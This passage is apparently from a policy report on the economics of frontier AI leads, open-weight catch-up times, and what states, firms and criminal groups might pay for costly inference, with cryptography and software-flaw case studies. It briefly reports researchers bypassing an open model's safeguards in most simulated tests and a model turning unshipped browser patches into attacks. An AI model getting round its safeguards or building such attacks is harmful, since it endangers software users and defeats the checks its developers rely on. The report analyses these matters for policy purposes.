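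The size of r also depends more on the task than on national wealth. A government that badly wants one answer can put a whole year's budget into it, so a rival that is ten times poorer overall may still be able to spend as much on that answer. Between two large powers, r may be 3 or less, which at k = 10 gives a lead of under six months. The long leads in the table are over criminals, small companies and poor states.

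The formula also assumes that the rival benefits fully from falling costs. If the leader keeps its methods secret, or export controls stop the rival from buying new chips, the rival's costs fall more slowly. If they fall fivefold a year instead of tenfold, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits 34 months instead of 24. If costs fall tenfold a year but the rival's budget also doubles each year, k is effectively 20 and the wait is 18 months.

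Rising costs at the frontier lengthen a lead. If each year's new capability costs three times as much as the last one and the rival's budget doesn't grow, the ratio of cost to the rival's budget triples every year. At k = 10, each lead is then nearly six months longer than the one before. But the leader has to triple its spending every year, which it can't do indefinitely.

### How a rival can cut the wait short

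Pilz and colleagues expect that competitors, nation-states and major terrorist groups may try to steal the parameters of highly capable models. A thief avoids the cost of training a model but still has to pay to run it. Theft therefore ends a lead based on the cost of training or on the developer's refusal to sell, but not one based on the cost of running the model on each task.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can reduce both costs, since the copy may be smaller and cheaper to run. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), it rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that it might be an illegal distillation of both, but they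 did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Distillation requires the other model's outputs, so a developer can largely prevent it by keeping a model off the market, for example by supplying it only to a government. This does not make the model any harder to steal.

Open release spreads a capability most widely, because it gives everyone the model's parameters and nobody can recall them. It can happen without espionage if just one well-funded developer anywhere reaches the capability and decides to publish the parameters.

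The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available evidence of how long leads last. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it on an index that puts old and new models on one scale. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026.

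The lag is usually longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry estimated it at 6 to 7 months from the scores of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated 4 to 7 months that July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well in simulated network attacks as a closed model from June, about five months earlier.

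The pattern has exceptions. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in cyber ability to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. These estimates evidently vary by several months depending on the tests used.

All of these lags are far shorter than the two years that the formula gives for r = 100 and k = 10. With k = 10, a three-month lead implies a rival who can spend more than half as much as the leader, and a lead of six or seven months implies one who can spend between a quarter and a third as much. The open-weight lag is the time another rich developer takes to catch up and publish, whereas the formula gives the time until a poor user can afford the result.

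Running an openly released model can still be expensive. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If a task needs a thousand attempts and costs thousands of dollars on a closed model, it would still cost thousands at half the token price. A rich rival therefore has to wait only until a comparable model exists outside the leader's control, which in late 2026 took about two to seven months. A poorer rival must also wait for the running cost to fall within its budget, which could take years for the most demanding tasks.

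These lags may also understate how long a developer is the only one with a capability. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public, and points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government with access to such a private model would have a longer lead than one measured from public release.

### What is left when the rival catches up

A head start can produce two kinds of benefit, and only one depends on how long it lasts. If being ahead is worth v a month, the exclusive period lasts T months, and the leader also gets results with a lasting value of D, then

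value of early access = v × T + D

Shortening the lead from 24 months to 3 cuts v × T by seven-eighths, but it may not reduce D at all if the leader needed only a week to get the result.

Intelligence gathering is the simplest example of a lasting result. A government that has read a rival's secret message still knows what it said after the rival gets the same model. The information may lose value as the rival changes its codes and plans, but how quickly depends on the information. Details of a planned troop movement are useful for days, while an informant's name may be useful for decades. An improved chip design also keeps its value after everyone has the model that helped produce it.

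Early access can also have lasting value for defence, because a repaired vulnerability stays repaired after others get a comparable model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model arrived about five months later. Anthropic has an interest in showing that the restriction was worthwhile.

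Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, took the opposite view in June. He argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) that open-weight models had caught up with the best closed ones, so limiting access to the closed models no longer made sense. But CAISI placed GLM-5.2, that month's leading open-weight model, at the cyber level of a closed model released before Mythos Preview, which suggests the gap had not yet closed. He was right that the restriction could not last. By late September attackers could download GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues bypassed in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

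After a defender finds a flaw, the software's developers still have to write a repair and users have to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a study in which GLM-5.3 read repairs to the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw early but distributes the repair slowly can thus lose the benefit of the head start, and the published repair may show attackers where to look.

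A relative advantage, such as planning operations slightly better than a rival, disappears as soon as the rival catches up. The former leader can end up worse off if it has more computer systems to protect. Pilz and colleagues note that rich actors may still have an edge in defence, because they can run many more copies of the same model.

A company that leads for a year can sign up customers, build its model into products that are awkward to leave, and use its profits to lower its costs. Pilz and colleagues point out that such a company can stay dominant after competitors' models catch up. A state has fewer ways to entrench a lead in espionage or war, so it has to use its lead to get lasting results or keep paying for the next model. At the lags of late 2026, a state would have to replace its best model at least twice a year to stay ahead of other rich developers in cybersecurity.

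## Why states and other rich actors may pay more than the market

A state that keeps replacing its best model, or spends millions on a single question, needs the results to be worth more than they cost. It pays more than the market by buying tasks that every commercial customer would turn down, though it rarely pays more per token than a bank does. This can be sensible because the price of a task reflects only what paying customers expect to gain from it. That price largely leaves out four things a state may care about: benefits nobody can charge for, advantage over a rival, prevention of catastrophe, and results that lose their value if sold openly.

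### Benefits that nobody can charge for

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who haven't paid. National defence is the standard example. An army that deters an invasion protects everyone in the country, whether or not they paid, and protecting one resident doesn't make another less safe.

Markets supply too little of public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* shows why with an example of two people, Bob and Sally, and a radio station that costs 150 to build. Each values the station at 100, so together they value it at 200, and if they split the cost each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays for everything, Bob gains 100 and she loses 50. Sally has the same incentive to let Bob pay, so neither contributes and the station isn't built. A private good is worth producing when one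 buyer values it above its cost, but a public good is worth producing when everyone's valuations add up to more than its cost, even if no single person would pay for it.

Suppose ten million businesses use a piece of free software with a hidden flaw, and a repair would be worth $50 to each of them, or $500 million in all. Finding the flaw would cost $5 million in AI inference. No business will spend $5 million to gain $50, and each would rather wait for someone else to pay. A government can tax all of them and buy the search. A private buyer would fund it alone only if it expected to gain more than $5 million from the repair, as a very large bank might, and the other users would then benefit for free.

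Many ordinary inventions have some of this character. OpenStax's *Public Goods*, a chapter of an economics textbook, suggests that perhaps half to two-thirds of the social benefit of new inventions goes to people other than the inventor. The inventor's share is often still enough to make the work worthwhile, but a private firm providing defence could expect to collect almost nothing. Adam Smith made a similar point in 1776, when he assigned to the state public works whose profit could not repay any individual for the expense.

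*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this reasoning to the tests that researchers use to measure frontier models. It treats a published test as a public standard that any laboratory can use without paying the test's makers, so companies have too little reason to produce good tests. The shortage gets worse as models improve, because the tests need harder questions, which cost more to write.

A price can also overstate social worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that creates intimate images of people without their consent. A state estimating a task's worth therefore has to subtract the harm to outsiders as well as add the benefits.

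### Advantage over a rival

A state may also want a model for the advantage it gives over rivals. The market price does not reflect that value, because ordinary customers do not gain from it.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates what such an advantage could involve. In its scenario, which is not a forecast, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so each decade brings a century's worth of advances. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service life. These submarines deter an attack because an enemy can't find them, so the first state able to find them would gain a great deal of power over the United States. A seabed survey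 company might also buy the new sensors, but what it would pay depends on the value of its surveys, not on nuclear deterrence.

A state may also pay to avoid the harm it would suffer if a rival gained an advantage. Suppose that a breakthrough would be worth $500 million to whichever of two states got it first and would cost the other $500 million. A state that expected its rival to succeed would then have $1 billion at stake. If both states reasoned this way, they could pay for the same research and end up level. Each would have spent sensibly given what the other was doing, but neither would have gained on the other.

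Companies also value a lead, but what they can win is mostly limited to their competitors' profits, while a state may be protecting its territory or its ability to resist threats. It is uncertain whether more AI spending buys such a lead. Pruet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a country with ten times an adversary's computing power would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. They add that a country could invest too heavily in the wrong kind of AI and end up weaker than one that spent its money better.

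### Avoided catastrophe

Reducing the chance of a disaster has value even in years when no disaster would have occurred. The usual estimate of that value is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss. If a collapse of the electricity grid would cost a country $1 trillion, cutting the yearly probability of a collapse from 1% to 0.9% is worth $1 billion a year.

A company would struggle to sell a reduction in the risk of a blackout for anything like its value. Most of the people the reduction protects would never know they had needed protection, and they would be safer whether or not they paid. A power company would pay for part of the reduction, but its own losses in a blackout are much smaller than the combined losses of the hospitals, factories and households that depend on it.

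COVID-19 vaccines are an example of such a gap between social value and price. *Testing fractional doses of COVID-19 vaccines* gives an estimate that an additional course was worth $500 to $1,000 to society, depending on when it became available. Manufacturers' contracts paid them $6 to $40 per course. The social value was at least twelve times the price, and the economists who made the estimate argued that companies had invested far too little in factories as a result. The buyers were largely governments, which shows that a low price can persist even when the buyer has good reason to care about the wider benefit.

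### Results that lose their value in an open sale

Some results are valuable only while few people have them, so selling them widely destroys their value.

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Pruet and colleagues note that GCHQ kept the method secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. A company would have had to reveal at least part of the discovery to make money from it.

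Software flaws are a more common example. A software company that learns of a flaw will repair it, so a spy can no longer use it. The Christian Science Monitor's *FBI paid top dollar to hack San Bernardino shooter's iPhone* reported that companies tend to pay less for such discoveries than criminals or intelligence agencies do, and that people in the trade considered Microsoft's fee of $100,000 high. In 2016, the FBI paid $900,000 for a way into a dead gunman's phone. A senator later revealed that figure, according to Courthouse News.

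If a government keeps a software flaw secret to spy on others, its own hospitals and banks remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. The government should deduct that risk from the value of finding the flaw. Buyers and sellers don't advertise deals for this kind of work, so a developer's published prices and revenue are poor evidence of what its model is worth for it.

### A rule for deciding whether to buy

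A buyer can put these reasons into a single calculation. Let p be the probability that the model succeeds, V the value of success to this particular buyer, and C the cost of the attempt. The buyer should pay if

p × V > C

and if no cheaper method gives the same result.

Suppose a problem needs $5 million of inference, with a 10% chance of success. A firm could earn $10 million from the answer, but a state values it at $1 billion because solving the problem would close a dangerous gap in the country's defences.

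| | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected value at a 10% chance | $1 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the attempt | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected gain or loss | −$4 million | +$95 million |
| Decision | Refuse | Buy |

The firm and the state face the same model, price and odds, but they reach opposite decisions because V, the value each places on the answer, differs. A buyer should pay only if it values the answer at more than C/p, or $50 million.

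The state will still probably lose its money, since nine in ten attempts fail. The rule therefore suits a buyer who can afford many such bets. A state that spent $100 million on twenty independent problems of this kind would have an 88% chance of solving at least one, and a single solution would repay the total ten times over. A small country with only $5 million to spend might reasonably prefer something more certain.

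Now suppose that a team of human experts were certain to solve the problem for $2 million. Both buyers should hire the team. The firm, which refused the model, makes $8 million, and the state gets its $1 billion result for less than half the price of a model attempt that would probably have failed. Running the model first would give each buyer a 10% chance of not needing the team, which saves $200,000 on average. The most the state should pay for the model therefore falls from $100 million to $200,000, even though the answer is still worth $1 billion to it.

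The team can replace the model only if it offers the same result. If the team has only an even chance of success, the state should still hire it first, because it is cheaper and more likely to succeed. But if the team fails, the $5 million attempt is worth making, provided that the failure doesn't suggest the problem is insoluble. The firm would also hire the team first, but would stop there if the team failed. And if the state has to act within the month, a team that needs a year doesn't offer the same result as a model that needs a day.

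In practice, the buyer may not know what the alternatives are, as the FBI's purchase of access to a locked iPhone shows. In February 2016 the bureau was trying to force Apple to help it open the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and in March the FBI got in with an outside vendor's help. James Comey, then the FBI's director, called the fee "worth it" and hinted that it was more than he would earn in his remaining seven years and four months in the job. From that hint, WGBH's *FBI Paid More Than $1 Million to Access San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone* (2016) put the fee at over $1 million. A week later, Fortune's *The FBI Paid Less Than People Thought* (2016) carried a Reuters report that the price was below $1 million, which fits the $900,000 that emerged later.

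That September, Skorobogatov (2016) got around the limit on passcode guesses on the same model of phone, using cheap parts from local electronics shops. In his paper, *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, he called earlier claims that this approach was infeasible "ill-advised". He demonstrated it six months after the FBI's purchase, which may still have been right given what the bureau knew at the time. But the case shows that a buyer who places a high value on a result can conclude too soon that no cheaper method exists.

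### Private buyers with unusual stakes

The rule can also apply to private buyers, since some of them value a result many times as highly as an ordinary customer would.

AI companies are the most obvious example of rich actors that may pay more than the market. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. A discovery that cut this spending by 1% would save $50 million a year, so a $5 million attempt with a 10% chance of success would break even on average from the first year's savings alone. The company would keep saving in later years and could apply the discovery to every model it trained. It would also get the computation at cost and could keep the method secret. An AI company may therefore benefit from running its most expensive model for its own researchers before the model has any outside customers.

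For other large firms, V grows with the size of the business. An airline with a $10 billion fuel bill would save $100 million a year from routes that used 1% less fuel, so the same attempt would be worth $10 million to it. An airline with a $100 million fuel bill would save only $1 million and should refuse. Some commercial buyers would therefore pay for very expensive tasks, but only if their operations are large enough for a small improvement to save a lot of money.

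Investors accept losses now for a chance at very large profits later. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's planned spending on research, development and testing that year at about $140 billion, and think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Governments may therefore get strategically useful models that investors have largely paid for. But investors eventually need a commercial return. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that borrowing far ahead of earnings leaves frontier developers dependent on the market's confidence, which can vanish for reasons unrelated to a model's value to the state.

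Foundations and wealthy individuals can pay for results that will never earn a profit. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* describes how the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, alongside governments, have funded vaccines that offer manufacturers little revenue, for diseases that could cause epidemics. After the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2015, a public-private partnership called CEPI began coordinating this funding. Funders can pay for promising work in advance, or promise a prize or a guaranteed market to whoever succeeds. A prize would suit expensive inference well, provided the developer can afford the attempts. The funder pays nothing for failures, and the developer, who knows the model best, has to judge the odds of success.

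A donor's budget usually limits how much it spends. A donor may value a cure at $1 billion but have only $20 million to spend on it, which buys four of the attempts in the example and leaves a 66% chance that all of them fail.

### What a criminal group could afford

Criminals also calculate differently from ordinary customers, because they keep the gain, which can be very large, and leave the losses to others. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group that had set the previous record with a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The buyer in this case would therefore be both a criminal group and a state. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director at the FBI, as saying that North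 Korea uses stolen money to fund weapons of mass destruction.

The thieves will not keep all of what they stole. Binance's partners and the authorities froze about $3 billion. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Suppose the group ends up with only a tenth of the remaining $3.3 billion, or $330 million. Spending $5 million on inference would still have paid off if it had raised the chance of success by more than about 1.5 percentage points.

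Even ordinary thefts are large. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis puts the average reported loss in North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency firms at $185 million in 2026, up from $50 million in 2021. At a 10% chance of success, an attempt to steal $185 million would have an expected value of $18.5 million before laundering costs.

It is unclear whether the Binance hackers spent much on AI. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, relays a Bloomberg report in which security experts suggest, based on the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks, that such groups use AI to research targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. Despite the headline, nobody has confirmed this, according to the article.

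The speed of the theft also raised suspicions. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the hackers moved the money in as little as 20 minutes. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis concluded that a computer must have approved the transactions, but ordinary software can do that. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, another analysis firm, thought the laundering that followed was probably automated under human supervision, not run by an AI agent.

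Ori Segal, who runs a security company, went further in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The hackers had used one of Binance's AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers, and he considered only this new. The rest of the attack used familiar methods, including a fake recruiter and a malicious file, and in his words "none of it required a model".

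Segal's account is the most specific of these, and it fits the second half of the decision rule. A gang that stands to steal billions of dollars could justify spending an enormous amount on inference, but a fake job interview costs far less. The theft is good evidence of what criminals could afford to spend on AI, but weak evidence that they need to spend it. Expensive models would become attractive to them as companies blocked the cheaper methods.

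### How a state can overvalue a result

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates used in it, and a state can keep making bad estimates more easily than a firm can. A firm that repeatedly pays $5 million for answers worth $1 million will run out of money, but an agency that does the same may never find out, because nobody buys or sells a country's safety and there is no market price to check its estimates against.

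Asking people how much they value a public good doesn't solve the problem, because they have a reason to understate the figure if their taxes depend on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An agency also has a reason to overstate the figure if its budget depends on it. Secrecy can also keep outsiders from checking. When news organisations sought details of the FBI's phone purchase, a federal judge ruled that the vendor's name and the price were national security secrets, as Digital Trends reported, even though a senator had already publicly disclosed the price.

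In the example, the state could overestimate V by a wide margin and still be right to buy, since any value above $50 million justifies the purchase. But errors in V and p multiply. If the true value is $200 million and the true chance of success is 2%, the state has overestimated each fivefold. The attempt is then worth $4 million, so paying $5 million for it is a mistake.

Such errors are unlikely to be random. Political scientists use the term threat inflation, which Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall define as attempts by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify (quoted in the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*). Brito and Watkins (2012) applied the idea to cybersecurity, arguing that contractors, officials, politicians, journalists and academics each have their own motives for exaggeration. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* explains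 that the exaggeration lasts because the benefits of a security programme go to a few people while its costs are spread across everyone. A $100 million programme may keep one contractor in business but costs each of 200 million taxpayers only 50 cents, so the contractor is much more likely to lobby than they are.

AI suppliers have plenty to gain from defence contracts. Chatham House cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology firms between 2018 and 2022. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI defence contractors increased their yearly spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from these contractors and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. These sums are still small compared with those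 of the largest traditional contractors.

Critics say the idea of an AI race with China exaggerates the threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the race brings AI firms state support and lets them portray regulation as a danger to the nation. Pruet and colleagues' claims call for similar caution, since OpenAI would profit if governments accepted that computing power determines national power. However, their warning about investing in the wrong path goes against OpenAI's interest.

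The idea of a race can also weaken the checks on spending. In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Singh (2026) examines a January 2026 memorandum in which the US Secretary of Defense told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", or of a model not behaving as intended. The memorandum also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI laboratories can measure who is ahead, so the government has to rely on figures from companies that profit from those figures.

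The decision rule stops working if officials treat the value of winning as unlimited. Any chance of success above zero, multiplied by an infinite value, exceeds any cost. Every project then passes, including two that contradict each other, and the rule can't rank them. Very large finite values cause nearly the same problem. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a $5 million project passes if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more than one in 200,000. Nobody can measure so small a change, so anyone seeking funding can claim that their project would achieve it.

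### Replies and the limits of oversight

An interested party can still be right. *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and Resulting Nuclear Paradox* (2022) is right that many Americans had overestimated Russia's conventional forces before it invaded Ukraine, but Russia did invade. *Alarums and Excursions* also sets out to explain why governments are often slow to react to new threats, so they risk undervaluing a result as well. And Singh overstates how little outsiders can know, because the British and American government institutes that test frontier models have measured the gap between open-weight and closed models without relying on sellers' claims.

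An agency can also estimate p before it commits much money, by running the model on twenty old problems of the same type that the agency already has answers to and counting how many the model solves. This is much better than relying on the seller's estimate, though the success rate on a new problem may differ, particularly if the old answers were in the model's training data.

V is harder to check, but a fixed budget helps. Suppose an agency has $20 million and receives ten proposals at $5 million each, all of which pass the rule by their sponsors' estimates. It can fund only four, so calling a project vital is no longer enough to get it funded, and each sponsor has a reason to find fault with the others' figures. This competition improves the ranking of projects within the budget, but it does less to show whether the budget is too large, because all ten sponsors would like it to grow.

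American law applies a version of the decision rule to large weapons programmes. When a major programme's unit cost rises past a critical threshold, *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to cancel it unless he certifies to Congress in writing that it is essential to national security, that no alternative would meet the military requirement acceptably at lower cost, and that it matters more than the programmes whose funding will be cut to pay for it. The Pentagon's cost assessment office must also find the new cost estimate reasonable.

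The Sentinel, a new land-based nuclear missile, went through this process in 2024. *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* (Liang, 2024) reports that its projected cost had risen 81% to $141 billion. The Pentagon studied four or five alternatives, including keeping the existing missiles until 2070, rejected them all as inadequate or more expensive, and then certified the programme. The review did lower the estimate from $160 billion to $141 billion by simplifying the launch facilities. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force alone would apparently have to absorb the overrun, which gave the people running its other programmes a reason to care about the price.

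The case also shows that the law requires officials to compare ways of meeting a military requirement but lets them take the requirement itself as given. Two legislators, John Garamendi and Elizabeth Warren, had asked for estimates of keeping the old missiles until 2030, 2040 or 2050, but the Pentagon did not consider those options. Garamendi also objected that the review did not address whether the country needed land-based missiles in such numbers. In terms of the rule, the review tested C and the alternatives but left V to the department that wanted the missile.

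Officials also certify programmes readily. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reported that the Pentagon once certified six over-budget programmes together, including the Joint Strike Fighter. Certified programmes still face outside scrutiny. In February 2026, the *National Security Snapshot* from GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, still listed critical risks in the move to Sentinel, and legislators can refuse to fund a certified programme.

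Spending on inference would mostly escape this process. The law covers major acquisition programmes, and a single $5 million attempt is far too small to count as one. An agency could make hundreds of such attempts, each with its own secret estimate of V, without having to certify that no cheaper method existed. To impose the same discipline, legislators would have to review total spending, how often earlier attempts had succeeded, and what the agency had done with the answers.

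## Codebreaking, software flaws and model testing as test cases

Companies, officials and journalists have published some evidence of what expensive AI tasks cost and achieve in three fields close to national security: breaking codes, finding flaws in software and testing new models. Anthropic has published the cost of two codebreaking results, but nobody has done so for the more serious discoveries behind the official warnings of December 2026. The largest sum is what the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects the government's classified networks, reportedly spends on testing. That figure comes from anonymous sources.

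### HAWK and the $100,000 attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or piece of software comes from its stated sender. An international team that included Leiden University researchers designed it to withstand quantum computers, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). These machines are still in development but could break most signature schemes now in use. NIST, the American standards agency, asked for more quantum-resistant signature schemes in 2022, and HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

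Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. For the smallest version, the estimated work to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the result on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

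Anthropic puts the cost of the discovery at about $100,000. That is what an outside customer would have paid to use the model, so Anthropic's own computing cost may have been lower. The figure excludes the researcher's salary and the cost of training the model. It may also exclude failed attempts, because Anthropic does not say how many other schemes it attacked without success. If only one such project in ten worked, each success would cost about $1 million, which is still small for a government.

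A second result cost about the same. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher is unaffected, and even the attack on the weakened version remains completely impractical. The project produced a billion output tokens, so its average price was at most about $100 per million, two and a half times the list price of Fable 5.2's output. Most of the expense came from the number of tokens.

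The $100,000 does not include the work of checking the answers. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish on a computer. Nobody can run the AES attack, which the model found in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. An outside cryptographer, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), considered the two results very different in quality, so what $100,000 buys can vary considerably.

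The HAWK result had no obvious buyer. No company used the scheme in a product, so none had anything to repair. Everyone who might one day have relied on HAWK gained from learning of the weakness early, but each could have waited for somebody else to pay. A foreign intelligence service might have paid $100,000 to find the weakness and keep it secret, hoping that HAWK would be widely adopted, but the weakness lost that value once it was published.

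Anthropic paid to find out what its models could do, and the result also served as advertising. The sum was trivial for a company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, or $100,000 about every 80 seconds.

A government applying the decision rule could easily have justified the same purchase. Suppose replacing a flawed signature standard after its adoption would cost $1 billion. If HAWK had a 10% chance of adoption, and human reviewers had a 10% chance of missing the weakness before then, finding it early would save $10 million on average, a hundred times what the search cost.

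But the attack gave no state a new capability against another, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The attack matters strategically because it showed how capable the model was at codebreaking. A year earlier, according to Anthropic, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

### The December 2026 encryption warnings

The discoveries that companies reported to the US government later in 2026 concern cryptography already in use. Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, the oldest widely used method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into primes. Elliptic curve cryptography uses a different problem to get the same security from shorter keys. Both methods help protect web traffic, private messages, online banking and cryptocurrency wallets (Sabin and Olson, 2026, *Do not ignore this. Do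 not underestimate it*). People trust them mainly because decades of attempts to break them have failed.

On December 2, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It told operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The agency called AI and quantum computing together a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

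These two statements are compatible. The first was mainly for people protecting secrets that must last for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Some devices also have cryptography built into their hardware, which owners may be unable to update. A weakness that nobody can exploit in 2026 still matters to someone buying a military radio that will be in service in 2040.

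Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the government's guidance that night. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI with more detail. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

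Anthropic had published a different result on November 30, a theoretical attack on a family of mathematical problems called lattice problems, which underlie some of the post-quantum standards. Many people confused it with the undisclosed weaknesses, but according to the joint statement the two are unrelated.

None of these official statements named the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice deserves some weight because he had received a private briefing, but he gave it as a precaution. The NSA's written guidance is more cautious. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency tells operators to remove several methods the government had never approved for these systems, but does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them. It even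 accepts a larger version of RSA as a temporary measure.

Outside experts were also calm, agreeing that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). British officials confirmed the existence of an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Still, Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography, called the NSA's warning "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

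*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computation. According to the article, the administration then asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials reportedly feared that China might steal the work. Axios named no sources for these claims.

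Nobody has confirmed the request on the record. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, notes that the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but part of it looks like an argument against one. In it, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It is well established that the weaknesses exist, but the evidence for the request, though plausible, comes from one article.

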